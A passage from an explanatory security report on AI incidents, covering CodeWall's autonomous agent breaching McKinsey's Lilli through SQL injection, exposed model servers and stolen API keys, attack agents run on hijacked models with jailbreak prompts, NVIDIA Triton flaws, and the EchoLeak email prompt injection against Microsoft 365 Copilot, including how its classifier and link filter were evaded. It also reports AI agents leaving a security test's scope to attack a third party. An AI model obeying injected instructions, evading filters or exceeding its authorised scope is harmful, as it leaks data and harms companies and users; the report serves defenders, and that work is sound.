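| 2 March | McKinsey's head of security replies and asks for evidence; McKinsey closes the open endpoints, blocks the public documentation and takes its development environment offline |
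| 9 March | CodeWall publishes its report |
| 11 March | McKinsey posts a statement |

McKinsey (2026) says it fixed the flaw "within hours". That fits CodeWall's dates if the hours are counted from Monday 2 March, since CodeWall had sent its email on a Sunday. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* cites a person close to McKinsey who dated the warning slightly earlier, to the end of February.

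Neither company has explained why McKinsey took the development environment offline even though CodeWall says the data came from production. McKinsey may have done it as a precaution, or a development server may have been connected to live data, which would be a separate failure.

Kiledjian thinks nine days was too short. Closing a hole takes less time than searching for related flaws and finding out whether someone else had used it first. McKinsey did agree to the date, according to Price, and its staff read and amended CodeWall's article before publication.

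### Why the model made an ordinary flaw worse

D'Angelo classes the case as an application-security failure that reached an AI system, because the agent did not have to persuade Lilli's model to do anything. The agent could have carried out the same attack on a hotel booking site with the same faults, and a model that refused every harmful request would not have stopped the attack.

On a booking site, an attacker could have stolen or altered records. Lilli's database also held its system prompts, which governed how it answered, what it cited and what it refused. CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them with a single database command, without releasing any new code. Consultants would have kept using the same website and trusting its answers.

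This is more powerful than prompt injection, in which the attacker's text competes with the operator's instructions. Overwriting the system prompt replaces those instructions in the source the model should trust most, so training a model to follow its system prompt more faithfully would make this attack more effective.

CodeWall suggests that altered prompts could have distorted financial advice, removed safeguards, or made the model include confidential facts in text that consultants send to clients. D'Angelo adds that an attacker could instead change the search settings or access rights in the same database. The model would then give ordinary-looking answers based on the wrong documents or on another employee's history.

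CodeWall does not claim to have changed a prompt, and it has not published evidence that it could. An injection can overwrite a prompt only if the application's database account has permission to change the table that stores it. In some cases, the software must also accept a second command in the same request. Kiledjian notes that the report does not show the limits of the account's privileges.

### Ninety-five prompts or ninety-five configurations?

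CodeWall's report lists "95 configs across 12 model types" under a heading that covers both system prompts and model configurations. CodeWall doesn't say how many prompts there were, and the number may not be 95, because some configurations might hold only a model's name and settings, and several could share one prompt.

Several later accounts describe the 95 configurations as 95 prompts. The Stack quoted a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11 who referred to 95 writable system prompts. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) and DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) also refer to 95 prompts. CodeWall's report supports only the claims that the agent found 95 configurations, that Lilli's prompts were in the database, and that CodeWall believed it could change those prompts.

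Other figures were inflated in the same way. CodeWall reported 57,000 user accounts, which the consultancy Milliman described as the credentials of 57,000 users, although CodeWall does not claim to have found any passwords. CodeWall is unclear about the 728,000 files. Its report lists them by type and mentions download addresses, while the Financial Times describes a list of file names. The person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the files were stored separately and were "never at risk".

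### What the agent could reach and what it read

CodeWall says the database held 46.5 million chat messages in plain text. At 500,000 prompts a month, thirty months of use would produce about 15 million prompts, or 30 million messages if each prompt had one reply. Usage may have been higher, so the total is believable. But an agent can get a total by counting the rows in the database, without retrieving any messages.

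Kiledjian separates what the agent could have reached, what it opened, and what it copied out. CodeWall mostly reports what the agent could have reached, while McKinsey's statement is about what was opened, so the two accounts could both be true. McKinsey says that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party accessed client data.

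CodeWall has an interest in reporting a large number, because it sells this kind of testing and its report ends with an invitation to get in touch. It published no screenshots or samples that would let outsiders check the figures. It is also inconsistent about how restrained the agent was. The report says the agent accessed only the minimum needed to confirm each flaw and measure its impact, while the teaser on CodeWall's *Research & News* (2026) page refers to what the agent "extracted".

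McKinsey has an interest in the number being small, because it advises large companies on AI. According to the Financial Times, it claimed in 2025 that AI and related technology made up 40% of its consulting revenue. McKinsey's statement on the incident covers client data but does not mention employees' data. CodeWall says the agent saw real employee identifiers and read individual search histories. A consultant's searches might well name a client, though CodeWall gives no example.

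The evidence therefore indicates that a serious flaw exposed a great deal of data. If CodeWall's account is accurate, the agent read some of it. The evidence does not show that anyone took 46.5 million messages.

### Would a changed prompt have left a trace?

CodeWall claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because the answer depends on what the target records.

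Databases usually keep a transaction log of every change so they can recover after a crash. The log is hard for people to read, and the system soon discards old entries unless an administrator archives them. An audit log is more useful to an investigator because it can show each command with the time and the database account that ran it, but administrators usually have to switch it on and choose what it covers.

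CodeWall does not say which database Lilli used. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, by default logs commands that fail, along with the error, but not commands that succeed. If Lilli used PostgreSQL with these defaults, a successful change to a prompt would have left no readable entry, but the failed commands from which the agent learned how to get in would have left several. With one setting changed, the server would also have recorded the new prompt's text.

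Even then, the entry would probably not have identified the attacker. An injected command runs under the application's database account, so the log would attribute the prompt change to Lilli's account. Investigators would have to match the time of the change against the web server's log, which normally records the caller's IP address. They would also need a reason to look, such as an alert for any prompt change outside a scheduled release.

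So CodeWall's claim applies to a badly monitored database, and outsiders cannot tell whether Lilli's was one. McKinsey's statement that there was "no evidence" of access is also hard to judge, because it means little unless the logs recorded what each command read. Many companies do not log every read because that takes much more storage than logging changes. The statement also covers earlier intruders, and if the flaw was as old as Price says, checking for them would take about two years of logs.

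### An AI agent as the penetration tester

Price told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of tokens. Mock attacks used to cost about $30,000 and take two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). The two prices cover different work. The $20 excludes the cost of building the agent, Price's own time, and any runs against other companies that found nothing. A hired tester also has to examine everything in the agreed scope, while CodeWall's agent could stop after finding one serious vulnerability.

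Unlike the scanner, which looks for known patterns, the agent read an unexpected error message, inferred what it meant, and used it to choose its next attempt, as a human tester would.

CodeWall has had similar results with other companies. *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* reports that CodeWall's agent began examining Boston Consulting Group on 12 March and found an endpoint that ran database commands from anyone, without a login. As at McKinsey, the API documentation was public. CodeWall also reported in March that its agent had broken into a company that makes an AI recruiter, and in April it published a report on Bain, a third consulting firm. Four successes suggest that the McKinsey result was more than luck, but CodeWall has not published its failures, so its success rate is unknown.

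Investors seem convinced by such companies. RunSybil, which also sells agents that attack software, raised $40 million in March 2026 (Goldman, 2026, *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI's first security hire*). CodeWall raised $4 million, and SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* cites the McKinsey test as a demonstration of its product. Price calls the product a permanent replacement for infrequent penetration tests. Frequent testing would suit assistants like Lilli, which change often, but a buyer would still need someone to judge the findings.

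People made some of the decisions, although CodeWall says there was no human in the loop and that the agent itself suggested McKinsey. Price told The Stack that he had asked a model for high-profile organisations with public disclosure guidelines. In the BCG case, the agent proposed the target and CodeWall's staff agreed before the test began.

Once the attack began, the agent decided how far to go. CodeWall told the Financial Times that the agent stopped trying to access files and reported the problem by itself. A human tester working under rules of engagement can phone the client on finding 46 million messages and ask whether to continue. An agent needs its limits set in advance, and a written instruction to stay in scope is a weak limit because the model may not follow it. A network rule that blocks every address outside the agreed list does not depend on the model following instructions.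 *AI models broke out and attacked a third party* (Bloch, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents left the scope of a security test in July 2026 and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Did McKinsey give permission?

McKinsey has a public disclosure policy on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report flaws to companies. Price argues that following it "counts as explicit authorization to test within their guidelines". Kiledjian answers that neither CodeWall nor independent reporters have confirmed that Lilli's production systems were in scope. DHInsights says the programme covers "designated" systems. If so, the list of those systems matters more than the existence of a policy.

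Disclosure policies vary widely. NCC Group, which itself does security testing, states in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that the policy is not an invitation to actively scan the company's systems, and it forbids automated scanners. By contrast, the US health department (HHS) states in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that it will consider research authorised if the researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow the policy.

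BCG's *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use* falls between these. In a version from September 2026, BCG promises not to sue or call the police over access "without authorization" by researchers who keep to its terms, but it does not permit that access. Researchers must stop testing as soon as they identify a flaw, and must confirm that they have not accessed customers' or users' personal data. CodeWall's report on BCG gives a count of 3.17 trillion rows and describes the contents of several collections, including employees' names. If the same terms applied in March, CodeWall's testing is hard to reconcile with the duty to stop, though CodeWall says it did only what was needed to show the impact, and BCG commented on the drafts.

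Price's argument is strongest for the agent's first steps at McKinsey. A company that invites reports of flaws can expect someone to notice an open endpoint and test it. The argument is weaker for the later steps, when the agent mapped the database and read employees' search histories. Price also told The Stack that CodeWall asked McKinsey for safe harbour, a promise of no legal action, when it reported the flaw. A tester with clear permission would have less need to ask. McKinsey's cooperation afterwards makes a lawsuit unlikely, but it does not show that CodeWall had permission on 28 February. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* (2026) calls the access unauthorised.

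A company also cannot authorise testing of systems that belong to others. CodeWall reports that Lilli passed 1.1 million files through outside AI services, and an agent that followed those files into a provider's systems would need the provider's consent too. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard promise that adopters will treat good-faith AI research as authorised, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it applies only to systems the adopter owns or controls.

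A company that welcomes such tests should list the systems in scope, say whether autonomous agents may take part, and tell testers when to stop. For a database flaw, testers can reasonably stop and report it once they have one harmless result that proves the injection works.

### Controls that would have stopped each step

Many of the necessary controls already appear as general rules in McKinsey's *Information Security Program Overview* (2025), dated a year before the attack.

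| What the agent used | Control that would have stopped it | Related rule in McKinsey's overview |
|---|---|---|
| Public API documentation | Show it only to staff who have logged in | Deny access by default |
| 22 endpoints without a login | Refuse every caller without a valid login at a shared gateway; before each release, call every endpoint without credentials and block the release if one answers | Deny access by default |
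| Field names inside database commands | Accept only names on a fixed list; search the code for commands built from callers' text | Review code and run penetration tests before launch and periodically |
| Detailed error messages | Send callers a generic error, keep the details in an internal log, and raise an alert after several failures | Use intrusion-detection software |
| An account that could reach the whole database | Give the search endpoint an account that can only add search records | Grant the least privilege necessary |
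| Other employees' search histories | Check on every request that the caller may see that record | Grant access only to those who need to know |
| Prompts that the application could overwrite | Let the application read prompts but not change them | Use change management with rollback and separate duties |

Requiring a login would have stopped this agent, and missing logins are also the main fault in many model servers that owners leave open to the internet. But a login would not have been enough, because more than 40,000 employees could log in to Lilli and an attacker would need only one of their passwords. With the restricted database account, an attacker who logged in and used the injection in the search endpoint would have reached a list of searches but no chats or prompts.

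Companies keep prompts in databases so that staff can improve them without waiting for a software release. Lilli also had 384,000 assistants, presumably most of them made by its users, which is too many to put through a release procedure. The application can instead let employees edit only their own assistants. The few prompts that govern everyone's answers can be stored with the program code, where a second person reviews each change and engineers can restore an earlier version.

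If those shared prompts have to stay in a database, a separate service with its own account should make the changes. The application can also calculate a fingerprint of each prompt when loading it, and reject the prompt if the fingerprint differs from the approved one. The approved fingerprints and the audit log need to be on a different system, since an attacker who can rewrite the prompt could otherwise rewrite them too. Wharton likewise recommends version histories, integrity checks and the ability to reverse unauthorised changes. These measures protect against outsiders, but employees with the right to edit prompts can still skip the review, as happened with Grok in 2025.

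## Model servers left open and access keys stolen

CodeWall's agent got into Lilli through an endpoint that required no login. Many organisations that run their own models have also left the model server open without a login, and attackers constantly search the internet for such servers. Some want to use the model for free, and others want the keys and passwords stored beside it. A company that rents its model, like the railway, has no model server to leave open, but anyone who obtains its API key can use the model at the company's expense.

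### What the surveys counted

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN, which sells private network connections, found 36,769 AI endpoints reachable from the open internet. The researchers found that only 2% of these had an HTTP authentication gate, which makes a web server refuse callers without a valid password or key.

The other 98% are not necessarily open to strangers, because many applications without an HTTP gate send every visitor a login page and check the password there.

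Intruder, which sells scans of companies' internet-facing systems, ran the other large survey. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, explains that the researchers began with certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the security certificates that websites use. They picked out names that suggest AI, such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm", and arrived at just over 2 million hosts with about 1 million exposed services. "Exposed" again means reachable, so the million is the number of services Intruder scanned, not the number it found insecure. For four programs, Marr gives both figures:

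| Program | What it is for | Servers reachable | Servers without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Running models on one's own machine | 5,200+ | 1,652 | 31% |
| Langflow | Building AI workflows | 300+ | 25 | about 8% |
| Flowise | Building AI workflows | 2,650+ | 92 | about 3% |
| Open WebUI | Chatting with models through a web page | 12,000+ | 24 | 0.2% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the software. Ollama's server has no login of its own, so anyone who can reach it can use it unless the owner puts access control in front of it. Open WebUI requires a login unless the owner turns that off.

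A model server that requires a login may still let anyone create an account. TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers* describes a search by Cybernews, a security news site, which found 98 Open WebUI servers without authentication and over 2,000 with open registration. Counting only the servers without a login misses the second group.

Intruder's Ollama figure is the most reliable, because the researchers sent "Hello" to every server that listed a model and counted the replies. Some of the 1,652 may have been honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers. Intruder and Cisco chose their samples too differently for a comparison to show the upward trend that Marr sees. Cisco, which found 18% of exposed servers open in September 2025, used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for the network ports that each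 program uses by default. It found just over 1,100 servers, according to Tailscale's *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025).

Intruder and Mysterium both sell protection against the problem they measured. Their counts may be accurate, but each company had a reason to present them in a more alarming way.

### How servers end up open

Marr reports that many AI projects have no authentication when first installed and log the first visitor into an account that controls the whole application. Others come with example passwords in their setup files, which owners copy and never change.

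LiteLLM is a popular free gateway that gives a company's applications one address for many model providers and stores the company's keys for all of them. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by the cloud-security company Wiz of LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key (294 of 3,074, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways*, 2026). Software makers could prevent this by having the software generate a random key during installation and refuse to start with the default key.

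Authentication is also optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to tools. The first version left authentication out of the core protocol, and many operators don't use the authentication procedure added in March 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026). Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Better scanning may explain part of the increase. Roughly 90 services advertised a tool that runs commands on the host machine.

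Other servers are opened by accident. Ollama accepts requests only from its own machine unless someone changes a setting. Suppose a developer at the railway installs it on a rented cloud machine to compare a free model with the rented one. She changes the setting to reach it from her laptop, but the cloud firewall lets everyone else in too. When she moves to another project, she leaves the server running, and it may go unpatched and unmonitored. Keeper's article in The Hacker News lists test endpoints that become permanent among the usual causes of exposure, along with the assumption that an internal address is safe. Attackers had already compromised 45 of the 98 open servers that Cybernews found, and some of the infected servers had been up for over a year.

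Access keys cause similar problems because they often keep working for years. Developers paste them into programs and configuration files, and anyone who finds them there can use them. *Millions of Publicly Exposed .env Files Put Internet Services at Risk* (Mažonaitė, 2026) describes how a wrong web server setting or an uploaded project folder can accidentally put these files on the internet. Intruder's researchers also found chatbots that displayed their owners' API keys in plain text.

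Owners have little time to notice that they have left a model server open. According to AppSec Adventures' *LLMjacking* (2026), which summarises Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them*, Kaspersky's honeypot was a Raspberry Pi, a cheap miniature computer, set up to look like a powerful AI server. Shodan listed it within three hours, and it received 113,000 requests in a month. Of that traffic, 23% was aimed at finding or exploiting AI capabilities, and the rest was presumably the general scanning that reaches any machine on the internet.

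### Stolen access and who pays for it

Security people call the theft of model access LLMjacking. Visitors to the decoy tried to have the model parse technical documents, process social media data and write erotic novels. They also tried to use the machine as a relay to Anthropic's models, but none tried to take over the machine itself.

Thieves also use stolen keys to sell access to models. In January 2025 a US federal court unsealed a complaint in which Microsoft accused ten unnamed people of using customers' stolen API keys to reach its Azure OpenAI service, which rents out OpenAI's models. Microsoft said the group had resold the access and built software that let buyers generate images and get round the service's safety filters. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group used. In February Microsoft named four of the accused, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft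 did not explain in the complaint exactly how the group had obtained the keys.

A year later the security firm Pillar described a similar business that also used open servers. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that Pillar's honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. One group of machines searched for open endpoints, another checked which ones worked, and a marketplace sold access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. Attacks began within hours of an endpoint appearing in search results.

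Suppose thieves use a stolen key to generate 1,000 output tokens a second, enough for 20 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each. That is 86.4 million tokens a day. At $20 per million, the victim's bill is $1,728 a day, or about $52,000 in a 30-day month. A reseller who offers the same tokens at half price collects $864 a day and pays the provider nothing. A victim that runs its own server gets no such bill but loses computing capacity, and may notice only that the service has become slow.

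Since then, attackers have begun to use other people's models to run break-ins. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an agent that the security company Symantec described in October 2026. The agent looks for a model that anyone can reach and sends it instructions and a list of tools. The model chooses the next step, the agent carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The instructions tell the model to find new targets, exploit common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency.

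Symantec obtained all this because the operators mistook its honeypot for a working model and sent it their entire prompt. The request included about 74 tool definitions and a jailbreak that described reading secret files as ordinary development work. The honeypot did not run anything, so the capture shows what the operators intended but not how well the agent works. The honeypot also logged more than 127,000 requests from outsiders, mostly attempts to find model endpoints, use stolen API keys or read configuration files.

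Zenity Labs caught three other operators doing something similar between March and May 2026. Two used its decoy servers as the model behind automated penetration-testing tools, which companies can also use legitimately. The third ran a coding agent with a persona meant to suppress refusals. Symantec's agent looks less like an isolated case now that two companies have independently seen this kind of activity.

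An attack agent can be expensive for its host even if its answers are short, because it normally resends the conversation and tool definitions at every step. Assuming an average of 20,000 tokens per request and a price of $2 per million input tokens, 100,000 steps would cost $4,000, though a provider's discount for repeated text would lower the total. The host may also have to explain to the targets why the attacks led back to its model.

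### The keys beside the model

NadMesh, a network of infected machines that appeared in July 2026, searches for open AI services, but its operator mainly wants cloud keys. A thief with a company's cloud keys can reach its storage and databases as well as its models. The operator's dashboard shows a count of 3,811 unique keys for Amazon's cloud, though The Hacker News notes that several of the dashboard's figures contradict each other. XLab, the research group that analysed the network, found that more than half of the attacks NadMesh sent were aimed at Docker and Jenkins, two common tools for running and building software, and under 1% at the Model Context Protocol. AI companies therefore have a reason to secure their ordinary servers as well.

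Gateways are more valuable targets because they are built to hold keys. Microsoft (2026) investigated an intrusion through an exposed LiteLLM gateway and concluded that the attacker had probably exploited the gateway itself. One publicly known route combines two flaws. A function for testing tool connections let logged-in users run commands, and a flaw in the underlying web software could let an outsider bypass the login. Running commands through the gateway puts an attacker close to the stored credentials.

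Check Point, another security company, found two more flaws, described in ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. One let any account, even a read-only one, use administrator functions. The other let any user direct the gateway's requests to a server of their choice. Those requests carried the provider's key, so whoever ran the server would receive it. LiteLLM fixed both flaws in version 1.83.9. Both are familiar kinds of error, and a tester can look for them with two accounts, as with the passenger's booking.

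Keys can also leak through the prompts that a company sends to its provider. The security researcher HD Moore planted unique test keys and web addresses in nearly 2 million requests to AI services. He sent each secret once, to one provider, so its reuse pointed to where the leak had occurred. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says that attackers reused hundreds of the planted cloud keys, some within hours, and that Moore saw signs of compromise at three or more hosting providers. Some of the stolen requests had failed before any model started, which suggested to Moore that someone was copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems.

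OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests to many hosts, then dropped three providers. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), it also removed 125 endpoints from those eligible for zero data retention, under which the host promises to keep no copy of the prompts. A customer cannot check that promise from outside except by an experiment like Moore's. Moore advises companies to run models themselves where they can, or otherwise to deal directly with a major provider. Running their own models suits companies that can keep a server closed to outsiders, but the surveys suggest that many cannot.

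### A flaw in the inference server: NVIDIA Triton

A server can be vulnerable even when its owner has followed the manual. Triton, NVIDIA's free inference server, runs models made with many different tools and hands each request to a backend, a component for one kind of model. In August 2025, Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* showed how an outsider without a login could take over the server through its Python backend.

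That backend is split into two programs, one that handles incoming requests and one that runs the model. They exchange data through shared memory, a region of the computer's memory that both can open by name. The design relied on outsiders not knowing the name. For speed, Triton also let users place a large input in a shared memory region and tell Triton the region's name, instead of sending the input over the network.

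Wiz found that an oversized request could cause an error whose message included the full name of the backend's private memory region. Triton also accepted any region name a user supplied, without checking whether the region belonged to the user or to Triton. An outsider could therefore send back the leaked name and have Triton read from and write to the backend's private memory through ordinary requests. The backend relied on the contents of that memory, including the messages that direct its work, so altering them could give the outsider control of the machine. Wiz withheld the details of this last step.

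From there, an intruder could copy the models, read users' data, change the models' answers and attack other machines on the network. The Hacker News (2025) lists severity scores of 8.1 and 7.5 out of 10 for two of the three flaws. Wiz calls the leaked name a minor information leak, and it would probably look harmless in a scanner's report. As with Lilli, a generic error message would have made the attack harder.

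Wiz reported the flaws to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released fixes 81 days later, on 4 August. Owners had to update both the server and the Python backend to version 25.07. OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), a public vulnerability record, lists every earlier version as affected by the first flaw. Other backends use the Python backend internally, so owners might have been running it without choosing it. NVIDIA's advisory covered more than a dozen flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models*. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Wiz's Nir Ohfeld knew of no attack that had used the chain.

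### What each protection stops

A login at a gateway keeps strangers from using a server like Ollama, which has no login of its own. The gateway should also pass on only the requests that the application needs. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, from Insecure Stack, points out that anyone who reaches an open Ollama server can delete its models or create new ones with their own system prompts. A chat application needs neither function, and no outside user needs to register memory in Triton. A gateway that refused requests to register memory would have blocked Wiz's second step even before the patch existed.

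The gateway then needs its own protection because it holds the keys. Its owner should replace the example master key and keep the administrators' functions off the public address. A firewall rule can allow the gateway to connect only to the providers it uses. With that rule, a user who exploited Check Point's second flaw could not have sent the keys to a server elsewhere.

Putting the model server on a private network removes it from Shodan's listings. Insecure Stack recommends setting Ollama to accept requests only from its own machine, or reaching it through a VPN, an encrypted connection that only approved devices can join. This stops outsiders who scan the internet. The server still needs a login, because a private network does less against someone who has already broken into another machine on it, or who gets an internal program to make requests for them, as the outdated video software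 in Microsoft's red-team case would have done.

Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use them. If a key expires after an hour, one that a developer accidentally published last month is useless. Expiry would have helped less against the fastest thieves in Moore's experiment, who used some keys within hours, and an intruder who controls the gateway can wait for the next key. Keys should therefore also have limited permissions. A key for the railway's assistant should work for one model and only from the railway's own addresses, with no right to read storage or manage accounts. The attackers in Moore's experiment used the stolen cloud keys to add user accounts, which would have kept working after the owner cancelled the keys. They could not have done this with keys that lacked the right to create users.

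A spending cap limits the loss when the other measures fail. At the rate worked out above, thieves spend $72 an hour. If the railway normally spends $60 a day and caps the key at $200, they reach the limit in under three hours. An email alert at the same threshold would not stop them, and on a Friday night nobody may read it until Monday. The railway can also give each application its own key and cap, so that thieves who steal a test key use up only the test budget and cannot shut down the refund assistant.

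Patching closes known flaws, provided the owner knows which software is running. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* warns that LiteLLM sits inside many other products, so a company may have it without having installed it. Owners also need to install patches quickly. In a sample of installations of one AI tool, Marr found serious known flaws in over 90%. A week later, researchers had discovered another flaw overnight, and none of the installations had the fix. For the 81 days before NVIDIA released its fix for Triton, owners of Triton servers had no patch to install, and their protection depended on who could send requests to the server.

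Logs can reveal a theft that the other measures missed. For each request, the gateway should record the key, the caller's address, the model, the number of tokens and the tools offered to the model. If the refund assistant has three tools, a request with 74 did not come from the assistant. If all the railway's applications share one key, the key won't identify which one sent a request. Like the audit log for prompt changes, these records should be kept on a separate machine. They are also the main hope of catching someone with valid credentials, such as the outsiders who reached a restricted Anthropic model through a contractor's access in 2026.

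## EchoLeak, 2025: hidden instructions in a document the model reads

An attacker can also get data out of a deployed model without a key, a login or an open server, by sending text that someone's assistant will read. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose a company's internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

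Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches her mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats for relevant passages and gives them to a model with the question. Only employees can ask it questions, and it can read only what the person asking may read. But anyone can email an employee, and Copilot searches those emails too.

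### From an email to a leak

Aim's disclosure, by Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes a chain of steps. At each one, Microsoft's design relied on an assumption that usually holds:

| Step | Assumption | Control that failed or was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Plain text with no attachment is harmless | Ordinary email filtering |
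| Microsoft checks it for injected instructions | Instructions meant for an AI look different from a request to a colleague | Input classifier |
| Copilot retrieves passages for an answer | A relevant passage can go into the prompt, whoever wrote it | Separation of sources by trust |
| The model writes the answer | The model will treat the email only as information | Limit on what outside text can make the model do |
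| Microsoft removes outside links from the answer | Links appear in the usual notation | Output filter |
| The browser displays the answer | Approved sites do not pass requests on to other sites | Content security policy |
| The employee reads the answer | The answer shows where its contents came from | Source references |

Microsoft's classifier checked for messages containing instructions for the assistant. Aim's researchers got past it by wording the email's instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioning AI. They also covered many everyday office subjects in the email so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions.

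Once the email was in the prompt, its instructions could refer to everything else there, and the model put sensitive details into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the model to a high-privilege program that an ordinary user runs to open files they could not open otherwise.

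The attack still had to get the data out of the company, and a web address can carry data because the server that receives a request can record the full address. Microsoft's filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed some valid ways of writing them. The researchers then replaced the link with an image, which a browser fetches automatically when it displays a page.

The browser enforced a content security policy, a list of sites from which the page may load images. Ravia's copy of the list has more than two dozen entries, and one covered a Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. The browser requested the image from Teams, which forwarded the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server. An earlier version of the attack went through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for company websites, but worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to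 the attacker's site.

The attacker also wrote in the email that its reader should not refer to it, so Copilot's answer did not name it as a source. The employee might have noticed a broken image.

The attack could reach anything in the model's context, meaning all the text the model was given for that conversation. According to Ravia, this included the chat history, the passages Copilot had retrieved and details such as names. The attacker had to wait for a question that brought the email into the context, and could take only the other text in the context at that time.

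Aim describes EchoLeak as the first zero-click attack of its kind on a widely used AI product. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a blog post named after Ravia's, the programmer Simon Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which the data left when the user clicked a link. The two descriptions are compatible, since Aim mainly removed the need for a click.

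### Severity, repair and harm

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, scored it 7.5 (high). They disagreed on two points, according to the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. Microsoft judged that the attack crosses from the flawed component into something with separate permissions, and NIST did not. Under the scoring formula, that judgement alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6. Microsoft also judged that an attacker could alter some data, which accounts for the rest of the difference. Microsoft's higher score seems fairer, because an outsider's email reached documents that its sender had no right to see.

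Aim reported the flaw in January. Its technology chief, Adir Gruss, told Fortune that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and then found further problems in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers in May, so Copilot's customers, unlike the owners of Triton servers, had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Gruss thought five months was very long for such a flaw, and attributed the delay partly to the time it took to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them.

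Nobody has reported a victim. Microsoft told Fortune that customers were unaffected, and Aim knew of none. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, marks the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, also recorded no exploitation. These statements probably depend largely on what Microsoft could see, since a victim would have seen almost nothing. Microsoft was well placed to look, because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service, but its statement to Fortune does not describe how it checked.

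Aim has given two answers on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. In *EchoLeak*, a question-and-answer page, Aim Labs blames the default configuration and adds that organisations can set Copilot to ignore external emails. Microsoft may have added the setting between the two publications. In *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, Reddy and Gujral (2025) mention reports that the patches introduced such options, but they worked only from public documents and did not reproduce the attack.

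The repair closed this route, but in June 2026 researchers showed another: text inside a link could make Copilot search a user's data and add it to outgoing requests, though this time the user had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, on its servers, and nobody reported an attack that used it. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, advises administrators to look for abnormal connections to Bing's image addresses. That suggests the data left through Bing, which was on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025.

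### Why the model followed the email

Database injection has a complete remedy, the parameterised query, which Lilli's developers had used for values. Suppose a hotel's website uses one to look up guests by surname. The database first receives a command with an empty slot, works out what the command does, and only then receives the surname. If a visitor types a fragment of a command, the database searches for a guest with that name and finds nobody.

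Copilot's developers had no such remedy, because the outsider's email reaches the model in the same sequence of tokens as the operator's instructions and the employee's question. A developer can label the email as outside text, but the label is also made of tokens, and the model treats it as a boundary only to the extent that it has been trained to.

Zhou and colleagues draw five boundaries between parties who do not trust each other. Only the one inside the prompt has no point where it can be enforced. A gateway, by contrast, can reject an invalid key before the model receives anything.

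Gruss gave Fortune the same explanation, that agents use trusted and untrusted data "in the same 'thought process'". He expected the fix to be either improvised controls around each product or a new design that separates the two kinds of data.

### The NCSC's view: assume that someone will fool the model

David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's NCSC, thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have as good a fix as SQL injection does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), he warns web developers against relying on their experience with databases. They know that SQL injection has a fix and may assume that a product exists to fix prompt injection too.

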